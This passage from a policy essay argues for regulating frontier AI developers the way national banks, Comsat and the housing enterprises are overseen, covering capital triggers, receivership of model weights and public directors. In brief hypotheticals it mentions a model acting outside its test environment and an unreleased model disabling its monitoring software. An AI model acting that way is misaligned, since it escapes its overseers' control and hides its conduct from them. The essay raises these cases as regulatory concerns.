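| Sensitivity to market risk | How interest rates and prices affect the bank | How risk changes if someone steals a model or connects it to new tools |

When examiners find a problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the bank does not fix the problem, they can move to a private written agreement and then to a public order that carries fines. In serious cases, they can remove executives.

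Bank examiners' ratings and most of their findings are secret, and the bank itself may not publish them, mainly because a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which might destroy a bank that could otherwise have recovered. This reason has little relevance to AI developers, which have no depositors. Some secrecy would still be necessary, since findings about weaknesses in a company's security would help thieves steal its model weights. An AI statute could require the regulator to publish its findings after a delay and withhold only trade secrets and details that an attacker could use. Customers and other developers would then learn about problems without having to wait for a failure, as bank customers usually do.

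### Capital triggers

A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open, and their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of capital levels at which officials must intervene. The table gives the main thresholds for national banks from eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action*, part of the federal government's online code of regulations. The first three ratios use increasingly narrow definitions of capital and divide it by assets weighted for risk, so that a business loan counts for more than cash, while the leverage ratio uses assets without these weights.

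| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

A bank must pass every measure to stay in one of the top two categories. If a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $11 billion of total capital loses $4 billion on bad loans, its capital ratio drops to about 7% and it becomes undercapitalised. It must then submit a plan to restore its capital, and it faces limits on dividends and growth. A bank falls into the lowest category, critically undercapitalised, when its tangible equity is 2% of its total assets or less, and it normally goes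 to a receiver within 90 days.

Regulators can also treat a bank as if it were one category lower because of an unsafe condition or practice. They cannot use that power to put a bank in the lowest category, which depends only on its capital ratio, according to the equivalent eCFR rule for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises.

The comparison between banks and AI developers is weakest on reserve requirements. Bank losses come in dollars, and regulators have long records of how often borrowers default. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that help cause a pandemic or escape their developer's control. If Congress made OpenAI hold $50 billion in reserve, officials would have no way to tell whether that was ten times too much or a hundredth of what was needed. The losses would fall on people outside the company, and money could not undo most of the harm. A reserve would still help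 compensate victims of smaller accidents and pay for an orderly shutdown.

Congress could copy the mandatory response and drop the capital ratio. An AI statute might list observable events and attach a consequence to each:

- if a serious finding stays open for 60 days, the developer may not start a larger training run;
- if a model acts outside its test environment, as in the Hugging Face breach, the developer must suspend that model until examiners have inspected the safeguards;
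- if someone steals a model's weights, the developer must stop training until it has secured its systems.

These triggers would be cruder than capital ratios, and a developer could avoid some of them by not looking for problems. Examiners would therefore need to run their own tests, and the law would need to punish a developer that concealed an event more severely than one that reported it.

### Receivership for model weights and running systems

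When a bank fails, its regulator closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver, instead of sending it through ordinary bankruptcy. The FDIC takes control from the managers and shareholders. It usually sells the deposits and loans to another bank, often over a weekend, and pays insured depositors up to $250,000 each from a fund that banks pay into. When Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on March 10, 2023, the FDIC offered its staff 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay. The FDIC moved the business into a temporary bank and sold most of it to First Citizens just over two weeks later.

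If a frontier developer went bankrupt today, a court would try to recover as much as possible for the creditors, and the model weights could be the most valuable asset. The highest bidder might be the company with the weakest safeguards. A charter law could fix this by letting only a chartered developer buy the weights, with the regulator's approval. That would leave few possible buyers and lower the price, which lenders to AI companies would take into account.

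A solvent developer with a dangerous model would be a different problem, because selling the model would only pass the danger to the buyer. The receiver would first have to find every copy. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16-bit precision, which is common, so it fits on one small drive. Copies may also be in several data centres and with cloud partners such as Amazon. Taking over the company would not remove copies that had already been stolen, and a receiver could do almost nothing about a model whose weights were already public.

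Deleting a dangerous model would be irreversible and would destroy evidence of what went wrong. A cautious receiver would stop the model and keep one encrypted copy offline, with separate officials holding parts of the key. But an abrupt shutdown can also cause harm. A hospital may rely on the model to summarise patients' records, and an AI agent might stop halfway through moving a company's database. Customers would have to test a replacement model in their own software, which could take weeks, whereas a failed bank's customers can use their money at another bank the following Monday.

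A developer should have to plan for its own receivership. The OCC set a precedent when it invited financial technology companies to apply for limited national bank charters and required contingency planning from each. An AI developer's plan would list where every copy of the weights is, who holds the keys, which customers need notice and which engineers have to stay. The regulator could rehearse the plan once a year. Congress would also have to decide who pays for electricity and wages during the receivership. A fund built from charter fees might cover them.

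### Evidence that supervision affects banks

The effect of bank examiners is hard to measure because they spend more time on banks already in trouble, so simply comparing banks that get more and less attention would make supervision look harmful. Economists have used two quirks of the American system to avoid this problem.

State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining many of them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings of the same bank. Its main sample covered banks with less than $10 billion of assets and ratings of 3 or better from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The sample excluded national banks because only the OCC examines them.

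Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the states partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. Banks with more lenient state regulators were more likely to get into severe trouble later. Because a schedule set who examined each bank and when, differences between banks cannot easily explain the gap in ratings. The link with later trouble is less certain, because states differ in other ways.

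In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues thought that regulatory capture could explain some of the difference between state and federal regulators. A year later they instead attributed it to state regulators' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money, and found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. This later explanation should make drafters cautious about assuming that a federal AI regulator would be tough. Federal officials can be strict with a small bank in Kansas because its closure hardly affects the national economy, but they may feel about OpenAI the way state officials feel about a large local employer.

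Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied how much attention supervisors give banks. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors concentrate on the largest banking companies in each. A company might therefore be among the largest in its district while a similar company elsewhere is not. An early version of the study, summarised on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2016), found that the five largest companies in a district received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than similar companies outside the top five.

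The companies that received more attention made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less when the industry did badly, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is good evidence that routine supervision can reduce risk at low cost. But it comes from ordinary ups and downs, which happen often enough for economists to measure, and is of little help in judging whether examiners can prevent a rare disaster. The matching also cannot rule out every other difference between a district's leading banks and the rest.

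### What examiners missed at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a state charter, so it was supervised by the Federal Reserve and California, not by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

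In a review published seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix the ones they knew about. The bank had 31 open safety findings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

The ratings lagged far behind the bank's problems. From 2017 to 2021 examiners rated the bank 2, or satisfactory, overall and 1 for liquidity. In November 2021 they issued six findings on liquidity, including poor stress tests and an inadequate plan for a cash shortage. Some wanted to downgrade the parent company's governance rating, but officials decided they lacked enough support for a downgrade so soon after another team had called its governance satisfactory. They downgraded it in August 2022. Supervisors were still drafting a private agreement to make the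 bank fix its problems when the bank collapsed seven months later.

Several causes of the slow supervision of Silicon Valley Bank would apply equally to AI. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of the bank by at least three years. Supervisors hesitated to prepare the bank early because senior officials did not want them to apply the stricter rules before it crossed the threshold. The team that took over when it did had to start almost from nothing. The Federal Reserve's supervision staff also fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. An AI developer could grow even faster, so a regulator should assign examiners when a company's spending plans show that it will soon cross a threshold.

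Critics of the review think examiners did enough work but focused on the wrong things. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared the examiners' work to management consulting and called for more attention to the core risks that can destroy a bank. The open findings partly support this. About a dozen of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one, opened less than four months before the failure, concerned models of interest-rate risk. But the six liquidity findings were directly relevant, and the bank had more than a year to deal with them.

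Capital triggers did not help. Accounting rules let the bank leave out about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, so it still counted as well capitalised. Even in banking, where officials have had decades to refine capital measures, a formal trigger can miss a serious danger.

The review has limits as evidence. The Federal Reserve was judging itself, although it used staff who had not supervised the bank. Its *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and limited time. The review also says that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023) points out.

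### Narrower bank examinations since 2025

Bank supervision has changed so much since 2025 that an instruction to supervise AI developers "like national banks" would be ambiguous. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this would sharpen supervision, not narrow it. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025) reports that she also planned to cut the supervision staff by about 30%. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who had led the Silicon Valley Bank review, warned against narrowing oversight.

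In April 2026, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) gave Federal Reserve examiners more detailed instructions. Examiners may issue a safety finding only if a problem has caused significant financial harm to the bank or creates a significant probability of it. An enforcement action against an unsafe practice must meet a higher standard, an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm". Examiners must normally rely on a bank's own auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem. Horizontal reviews of the large banks now need a senior official's approval.

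The OCC and FDIC finalised similar standards on August 27, 2026 (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). In May, the banking agencies proposed the first major revision of the CAMELS rating system in 30 years. Under the proposal, weak risk management would generally lead to a management rating of 3 or worse only if it created material financial risk (Mondaq, 2026, *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System*). Banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposal left the legal meaning of "material financial risk" unclear (Campbell, 2026, *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*).

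Supporters of the new standards can argue that examiners at Silicon Valley Bank would have done better with fewer findings about passwords and more about bonds. But examiners told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that pressure to gather more evidence had already slowed them before 2023, and the new standards require still more evidence. Their first downgrade of the bank was also for poor management.

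An AI regulator could not use the new test as written because it measures harm to the supervised company's finances. A model that helped someone build a weapon could kill thousands of people while its developer stayed profitable, so Congress should define the relevant harm as harm to the public. Bank examiners may now give less attention to cybersecurity and careful procedure, but both would be central to an AI examination because stolen weights cannot be recovered. Congress should also put the most important examination duties in the statute, since the Federal Reserve made its changes through staff memos.

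### State charters, regulator shopping and preemption

The National Bank Acts were meant to replace state bank charters with federal ones, and in 1865 Congress imposed a 10% tax on state banks' notes to speed this up. Many banks converted. Others survived by taking deposits, which the tax did not apply to, and in 2012 there were about 5,000 state-chartered banks and 1,333 national ones. This dual system lets a bank change its main supervisor by changing its charter.

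Defenders say competition between supervisors protects banks from a single rigid regulator and lets states experiment. The mortgage lender Countrywide best illustrates the case against such competition. In March 2007 it gave up its national bank charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised and so lost income whenever one left. The office also supervised Washington Mutual, which in 2008 became the largest American bank to fail. In 2010 Congress abolished the office and restricted charter changes by banks under enforcement orders.

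A compulsory AI charter from one federal authority would prevent this kind of regulator shopping. If Congress let developers choose between federal and state supervision, it should copy the 2010 restriction so that a company could not escape an open investigation by switching. Even a single authority could face pressure to be lenient if three developers paid most of its budget, because losing one would leave a large shortfall. Requiring departing companies to keep paying fees for several years would reduce that pressure.

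National banks also value their charter because it can override state law. The Supreme Court held in *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996) that a state law does not apply to a national bank if it prevents or significantly interferes with the bank's use of its powers. In 2003 the OCC exempted national banks from a Georgia law against predatory mortgages, and the next year it claimed a broad exemption from state lending rules. After the financial crisis Congress told the agency to return to the *Barnett* test. Courts are still working out what the test means. *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024) concerned whether New York could make a national bank pay interest on certain mortgage accounts, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for a closer comparison with earlier decisions.

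An AI statute with a vague preemption clause could cause the same long uncertainty. To avoid this, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden only state laws that specifically regulated model development, and only for three years, as Hendrix explains. States would have kept control over deployed models. But a state law that required testing before release could count as regulating either development or deployment. The framework from the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal avoids the problem by leaving state law in place, but it lets 50 states add their own requirements.

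Banking law offers a compromise between these positions. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could not inspect national banks as a supervisor would, but could sue them for breaking valid state laws. An AI charter could similarly give federal examiners sole access to a developer's laboratories and weights, while state attorneys general could still sue the company.

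## Putting public directors on a private monopoly, as with Comsat

In 1962 Congress tried putting public representatives on the board of a private monopoly. The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, was the sole supplier of international satellite links to American users, and the president of the United States chose three of its fifteen directors. Jayapal's framework would also reserve three board seats for people whom shareholders might not choose, so Comsat's record is directly relevant to it.

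### Why Congress rejected AT&T and government ownership

In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned its own satellite network. President Kennedy wanted a system that would also reach poor countries, partly to outdo the Soviet Union. AT&T had little commercial reason to build such a system because most calls ran between the United States and Europe, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

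Legislators expected the market to support only one satellite system, so the debate was about who should own a monopoly. In *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, the economist Levin (1965) cites an estimate that a network of 20 satellites could carry about 7,800 voice channels by 1970, when even generous forecasts put demand at 4,650.

Nobody formally proposed giving the satellite system to AT&T alone. One Senate bill would have given it to a consortium of telephone and telegraph companies, which AT&T would probably have dominated. Another, from Senator Estes Kefauver, would have created a government corporation to build the satellites and rent out channels. Levin thought the case for government ownership was strong. The government had already paid for the rockets and much of the research, and it had no undersea cables to protect. Opponents feared that the government would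 then take over other communications businesses, and they expected a private company to hire engineers and raise money faster. A venture that excluded every existing carrier and equipment maker would have avoided conflicts of interest, but Congress thought newcomers would take too long.

Kennedy's compromise was a new company, owned half by the carriers and half by public shareholders. Kefauver and his allies called it a giveaway of publicly funded research and filibustered the bill. The Senate ended the debate with its first successful cloture vote since 1927.

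### How the charter divided control

The U.S. *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorised a for-profit company that would not be a government agency. Comsat incorporated in the District of Columbia in February 1963 and raised $200 million from its first share sale in 1964. The act reserved half of the shares for carriers that the FCC approved. No other shareholder could own more than 10%. Carriers could not count their voting shares in their rate bases, so telephone customers would not have to pay a return on the investment.

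| Who held the power | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Carriers | Elect six directors, with no carrier voting for more than three |
| Other shareholders | Elect six directors |
| President | Appoint three directors, with the Senate's consent; supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments |
| FCC | Regulate rates; enforce equal access and competitive purchasing; approve satellite designs, borrowing and later share issues |
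| Attorney General | Sue if the company departed from the act's purposes |
| Congress | Amend or repeal the act at any time |

Comsat also represented the United States in Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the satellites. Under the interim agreements of 1964, each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system. Comsat began with just over 60% of the votes and managed the network for the other members. Important decisions required its votes plus 12.5% from others, so Comsat had to win some European support. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and moved management to Intelsat's own staff by 1979.

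### A global system by 1969

Comsat achieved its main purpose quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Comsat shares the credit with the government and AT&T. The government supplied the rockets, and NASA had already tested a satellite like Early Bird in 1963. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Comsat's corporate secretary recalled hearing from its longtime president, Joseph Charyk, that European telephone authorities doubted the new company until AT&T said it would use the satellites.

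Comsat's choice of satellites is the best evidence that its public mission changed the technology and not only the ownership. AT&T might have linked America and Europe sooner by itself, but it planned to use medium-altitude satellites, which ground stations have to track across the sky. Levin puts the average cost of a tracking station at about $9.4 million, against $1.3 million for a station serving satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. Comsat and Intelsat chose the stationary kind, whose ground stations poorer countries could more easily afford. The armed forces also preferred this design.

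Comsat's monopoly slowed later innovation. The FCC protected Comsat from competing international satellites until the 1980s, and American opposition may have delayed such rivals for many years (Katkin 2001, *"Open Access" to Monopoly Cable Platforms Versus "Direct Access" To Competitive International*). In 1966 the FCC also decided that Comsat should sell mainly to other carriers, so a television network that wanted a satellite link usually had to buy it through a company like AT&T, which added its own charge. The FCC abandoned that policy in 1982, and in 1999 it let American customers buy capacity from Intelsat without going through Comsat.

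### AT&T as owner, customer and competitor

AT&T bought about 29% of Comsat and filled three of the carriers' six board seats, the most it was allowed. It was also Comsat's largest customer, and its undersea cables competed with the satellites. Breslow recalled that some people at Comsat thought the company's future depended on keeping AT&T happy. The limit on directors restricted AT&T's votes but not its bargaining power as a customer.

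The conflict became serious when Comsat considered using satellites to carry calls and television within the United States. Charyk told the COMSAT History Project that the carriers' directors abstained from discussing exactly how Comsat should enter that market. In 1972 the FCC made Comsat choose between leasing satellites to AT&T and running a system for everyone else. Comsat kept AT&T's business and entered the rest of the market through a joint venture. The FCC required Comsat to put these projects in a separate subsidiary that shared no officers with it. Breslow, who had a post in each company, had to give one up.

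AT&T then sold its shares. Congress had already prepared for carriers to leave by passing *Public Law 91-3*, a 1969 amendment that reduced the number of carrier directors as the carriers' shareholding fell.

Amazon and Google are likewise Anthropic's shareholders, computing suppliers and competitors. If a charter limited each of them to one director, Anthropic would still depend on their data centres. Comsat's experience suggests pairing any limit on board seats with equal-treatment rules for supply contracts.

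### Allowed earnings, basketball and the sale to Lockheed Martin

Congress made promises to Comsat's investors and customers that were hard to reconcile. According to Katkin, Representative John Dingell told the House in 1962 that investors would rely on Congress to see that the company could make "adequate earnings". But the act required the FCC to make sure any savings from satellites reached the public through lower rates. The company could argue that its shareholders deserved a high return for backing an untried technology, while customers could argue that the technology now worked.

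The FCC began investigating Comsat's rates in 1965 and ordered large cuts ten years later. Comsat went to a federal appeals court, where Judge MacKinnon wrote the 1977 opinion, and the dispute ended in a settlement in 1978. The case is poor evidence that Comsat had captured the FCC, which ruled against it on a matter worth a great deal of money, although the delay favoured the company.

As Intelsat took over its work, Comsat looked for other businesses. COMSAT (1983) lists a satellite television company and an environmental research firm among Comsat's operating units. In 1989 Comsat bought control of the Denver Nuggets basketball team, and in 1995 it bought the Quebec Nordiques hockey team and moved it to Denver. It also owned a film producer and a business that supplied films to hotel rooms. Comsat gave up these entertainment businesses in 1997.

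A basketball team has little to do with a global satellite network, so this was mission drift in the ordinary sense. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct inconsistent with the act's purposes but did not sue over the teams. The damage was limited because the satellite network already existed. An AI charter could prevent such drift more reliably by listing the businesses a developer may enter and requiring the regulator's consent for any others.

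By the 1990s Comsat faced competition from fibre-optic cables and private satellite companies. A 1999 U.S. Senate report argued that Comsat's special rules limited its access to capital in ways its competitors did not face. Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Comsat in 1998, but the 1962 act limited how much of the company it could own. After qualifying as an approved carrier, Lockheed Martin bought 49% in 1999. The ORBIT Act of March 2000 removed the ownership limits, and Lockheed Martin bought the rest that August. The same law ended many of the duties that the 1962 act had given the president and the FCC, according to notes in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Lockheed Martin decided that year to leave the telecommunications business and later sold what remained of Comsat in pieces.

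### What the three presidential directors could do

In 1965, a year after Comsat's first elected board took office, the law professor Herman Schwartz published a study of the company's presidential directors in the *Harvard Law Review*. The act set their terms at three years but barely defined their job. It did not direct them to represent the public, report to the president or protect the company's statutory purposes. District of Columbia corporate law applied where the act had no rule, so they presumably owed the company and its shareholders the same duties as the other twelve directors. A presidential director who gave confidential board papers to the White House might have breached those duties.

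Congress had been more specific in 1864, when it put five government directors on the board of the Union Pacific railroad, gave them places on its committees and required them to answer questions from the Secretary of the Interior. These directors still failed to stop the railroad's insiders from awarding themselves inflated construction contracts through a company called Crédit Mobilier. Public directors need access and a duty to report, but these may not be enough.

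The directors appointed to Comsat's board by the president had no staff of their own and no special right to information. Breslow said the board met once a month and that he and the chairman prepared its agenda. The company's managers sometimes lacked information too. David Melamed, the first corporate secretary, told the COMSAT History Project that the earliest directors had to make plans before they knew enough to judge whether satellites could pay for themselves.

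The three presidential directors could decide a vote only when the other twelve disagreed, as they would have if the carriers' six directors had opposed the other shareholders' six. If all fifteen voted, a majority was eight, so the presidential directors needed five allies. When the carriers' directors abstained, only nine votes remained and they needed two. Their influence should have been greatest on AT&T's conflicts of interest, but it is hard to find a decision that their votes changed. Their influence would have shrunk after AT&T left, because directors elected by ordinary shareholders then held most of the board.

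Presidents appointed prominent, busy people, including George Meany, who led the country's main labour federation, Frederic Donner, a chairman of General Motors, and Clark Kerr, president of the University of California. A 1965 U.S. Senate hearing considered William Hagerty, another university president, as Kerr's replacement. President Ford reappointed Donner after he had retired from General Motors (White House, 1975). These directors could offer general judgment and useful contacts, but they had little time to check an engineer's claims.

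Public directors also have drawbacks. Levin reported worries that foreign governments would hold the United States responsible for Comsat's actions, and that small investors would think the government had endorsed the shares. Patronage was also something of a risk. Breslow called the founding group "rather political" and recalled that one member, Bruce Sundlun, was the choice of Senator John Pastore, who had helped pass the act. Congress nevertheless used directors appointed by the president again at Fannie Mae.

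A drafter who wants public directors at OpenAI or Anthropic should give them technical staff, access to test results and a written duty to protect public safety. The statute should also let them tell the regulator about a danger without breaching their duty of confidentiality. Suppose a public director at Anthropic learned that an unreleased model had disabled its monitoring software. Under Comsat's rules, the director could raise the matter at the next monthly meeting but might be outvoted. With a right to notify the regulator, even a lone public director could call an examiner the same day, without needing other directors' support. Letting the director block the release alone would risk turning the post into a federal office.

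### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's 2025 report presents early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. It argues that a small group of countries could reach an interim agreement and postpone the hardest questions, as Intelsat's founders did. The report considers Intelsat a promising design if governments centralise AGI development, but does not claim that they should.

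Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, includes a draft treaty whose founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would pay one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside it. Half of its data centres would be in the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that no country could use them alone.

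The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions. Releasing weights, deploying a model or setting its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The plan ties votes to shares, offers 23% of the shares to later members and denies votes to companies. If companies bought all of that 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 voting shares, just over two-thirds. It could then meet the voting requirement alone and would need only the agreement of enough other founders.

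Weighted voting and a small founding group are the parts of Intelsat that transfer best, because neither depends on what the members are building. Intelsat also shows that the strongest country may accept limits on its power when it needs something from the others. The United States needed ground stations and radio frequencies then, and it now needs Dutch chipmaking machines.

The interim agreement is harder to copy. European countries accepted American control in 1964 because they expected to catch up and bargain for better terms later, which they did. Under Forethought's draft, the permanent agreement could come as late as five years after AGI exists. By then the country with the most control of the project might be too powerful for the others to bargain with. The report acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to give up influence if its lead were growing.

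Comsat also started with advantages that an AGI project would lack. It sold one service, and engineers could count the channels and measure the cost of each. Satellite technology was not fully proven in 1962, but the task was clear and success was easy to recognise. The federal government controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite, so AT&T could not proceed without the government's help. By contrast, private companies own nearly all advanced AI chips.

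The largest difference is that Congress created Comsat before anyone had a commercial satellite business to lose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI already have models, customers and investors. A ban on frontier training outside the project would take away the main business of any developer without a contract, which would probably sue for compensation. Congress could reduce the number of losers by giving contracts to all five, but they would then keep competing inside the project. Choosing one would create a monopoly. Satellite economics seemed to justify a monopoly in 1962, but one is not yet inevitable in AI, where several developers still compete.

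## Combining a public mission with private shareholders, as with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

As well as Comsat, Congress chartered two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Comsat's investors bore their own losses, but investors in the mortgage companies kept the profits of good years while the government backed the companies in bad ones. Congress never promised this support in law, and AI developers could gain similar backing without any legislator voting for it.

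Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders. They keep some, using borrowed money, and bundle the rest into mortgage-backed securities, which they sell to investors with a guarantee of payment if homeowners default. Congress set up Fannie Mae as a government corporation in 1938, turned it over to private shareholders in 1968, and created Freddie Mac in 1970.

### How the charters made borrowing cheap

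*Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a 2001 study by Lucas and Phaup for the Congressional Budget Office, lists the privileges in the two charters. The companies paid no state or local income tax and did not have to register their securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Treasury could lend each $2.25 billion, and federally chartered banks could hold unlimited amounts of their debt. No other shareholder-owned companies had these advantages.

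None of this guaranteed the companies' debts, and the companies said so in every prospectus. Investors still reasoned that the government would not have exempted the securities from its own protective rules if they were risky, and that it would rescue the companies in a crisis. They therefore accepted interest rates a little above the Treasury's but below those of the safest ordinary corporations.

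Cheap debt made growth profitable. In 1999 Fannie Mae earned an average of 7.08% on its mortgages and paid 6.18% on its debt, so it profited from nearly every mortgage it bought with borrowed money. The two companies' combined debt rose from $154 billion in 1990 to about $1.07 trillion in 2000. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that the companies set the size of their own subsidy by choosing how much to borrow.

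### How a 1.5% loss wipes out the shareholders

At the end of 2000, Fannie Mae owned $675 billion of assets and had guaranteed $707 billion of mortgages that other investors held. For every $100 of assets it owned, it owed about $97 and had about $3 of equity, the shareholders' own stake.

At Fannie Mae's 1999 interest rates, this company would collect $7.08 a year on the mortgages it owns and pay $5.99 on its debt. The difference, before expenses, losses and taxes, is $1.09, or 36% of the equity. The real Fannie Mae returned an average of 24% a year to its shareholders from 1995 to 2000.

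The table shows what happens when homeowners default and the company loses the same percentage on all $205 of mortgages it owns or guarantees.

| Loss on all mortgages | Total loss | Equity left | Loss beyond the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.03 | $1.97 | None |
| 1% | $2.05 | $0.95 | None |
| 1.5% | $3.08 | None | $0.08 |
| 4% | $8.20 | None | $5.20 |

House prices have to fall much more than 1.5% to cause a 1.5% loss on mortgages, because most owners keep paying and their down payments absorb part of any loss. But American house prices fell by about a quarter between 2006 and 2012.

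Lenders to an ordinary company with so little equity would demand higher interest or refuse to lend. Fannie Mae's lenders expected the government to rescue it, so they had little reason to do either. Its shareholders gained from every increase in size and could lose no more than their $3, however large the loss. The law barely restrained them either. Congress had set minimum capital at 2.5% of assets plus 0.45% of guaranteed securities, which comes to $2.97 for the small company.

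### Who received the subsidy

Lucas and Phaup estimated the subsidy to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by comparing the interest rates the companies paid on their debt with those paid by large, highly rated banks. They multiplied the difference by the new debt issued each year and added the savings expected in later years. They used a similar method for the guaranteed securities, then added the value of the tax and regulatory exemptions. They estimated that the two companies received $10.6 billion in 2000, passed on $6.7 billion to home buyers, and kept $3.9 billion, or 37%, for shareholders and other stakeholders.

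The study also estimated that the subsidy lowered mortgage rates by 0.25 percentage points, or about $500 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Wayne Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist, later put the reduction at 0.07 points, or about $140 a year. According to National Mortgage News' *Fed Study Questions GSE Subsidy*, he calculated that shareholders kept about 52% of the benefit, worth about $72 billion. The $72 billion reflects the lasting value of the companies' status, whereas the $3.9 billion covers one year's new business.

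Fannie Mae and the home builders' association rejected Passmore's findings, and housing analysts called several of his assumptions flawed, as Builder's *Faulty Equation* reported. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also argued that their debt was cheap partly because they managed it well. Lucas and Phaup accepted that this could make their estimate too high, though the banks they used for comparison also tried to make their debt easy to trade. The share of the benefit that reached shareholders is uncertain, but neither estimate supports the idea that home buyers received nearly all of the benefit.

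The federal subsidy to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept growing after the companies had finished their most useful work. The Congressional Budget Office's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* puts the subsidy to the two companies and the Federal Home Loan Banks, a third housing enterprise, at $23 billion in 2003, up from $13.6 billion in 2000. Holtz-Eakin (2005), then the office's director, credited Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with achieving their original purpose, a national market in which lenders could sell mortgages. But he cited an estimate that mortgage rates would have to fall by two percentage points to raise home ownership by just 0.5%.

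### A regulator weaker than the companies

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight to supervise the two companies' finances. Unlike bank regulators, the agency needed Congress to approve its budget every year, and it could not put a failing company into receivership. Only Congress could change the minimum capital ratio. The companies reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash.

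Freddie Mac admitted in 2003 that it had understated its earnings by about $5 billion, largely to make them look steadier. Their regulator then found that Fannie Mae had overstated its earnings. Fannie Mae cut its reported earnings by $6.3 billion and paid a $400 million penalty in 2006. The regulator's investigators concluded that executives had delayed recording $200 million of expenses in 1998 so that earnings would just reach the level that triggered their largest bonuses.

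The investigators also reported that Fannie Mae fought the examination. Its lobbyists encouraged an official investigation of the regulator and sought a spending-bill clause withholding part of the regulator's money until it replaced its director. This is better evidence of attempted capture than of successful capture, because the regulator finished its work and forced out Fannie Mae's chief executive. It also made both companies hold 30% more capital than the legal minimum. But in March 2008 it reduced Fannie Mae's extra requirement to 20% so that the company could buy more mortgages in a falling market. That July its director said both companies had adequate capital.

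Public directors made little difference. The president could appoint five of each company's 18 directors, a slightly larger share than at Comsat, but President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004.

### The 2008 takeover and later payments

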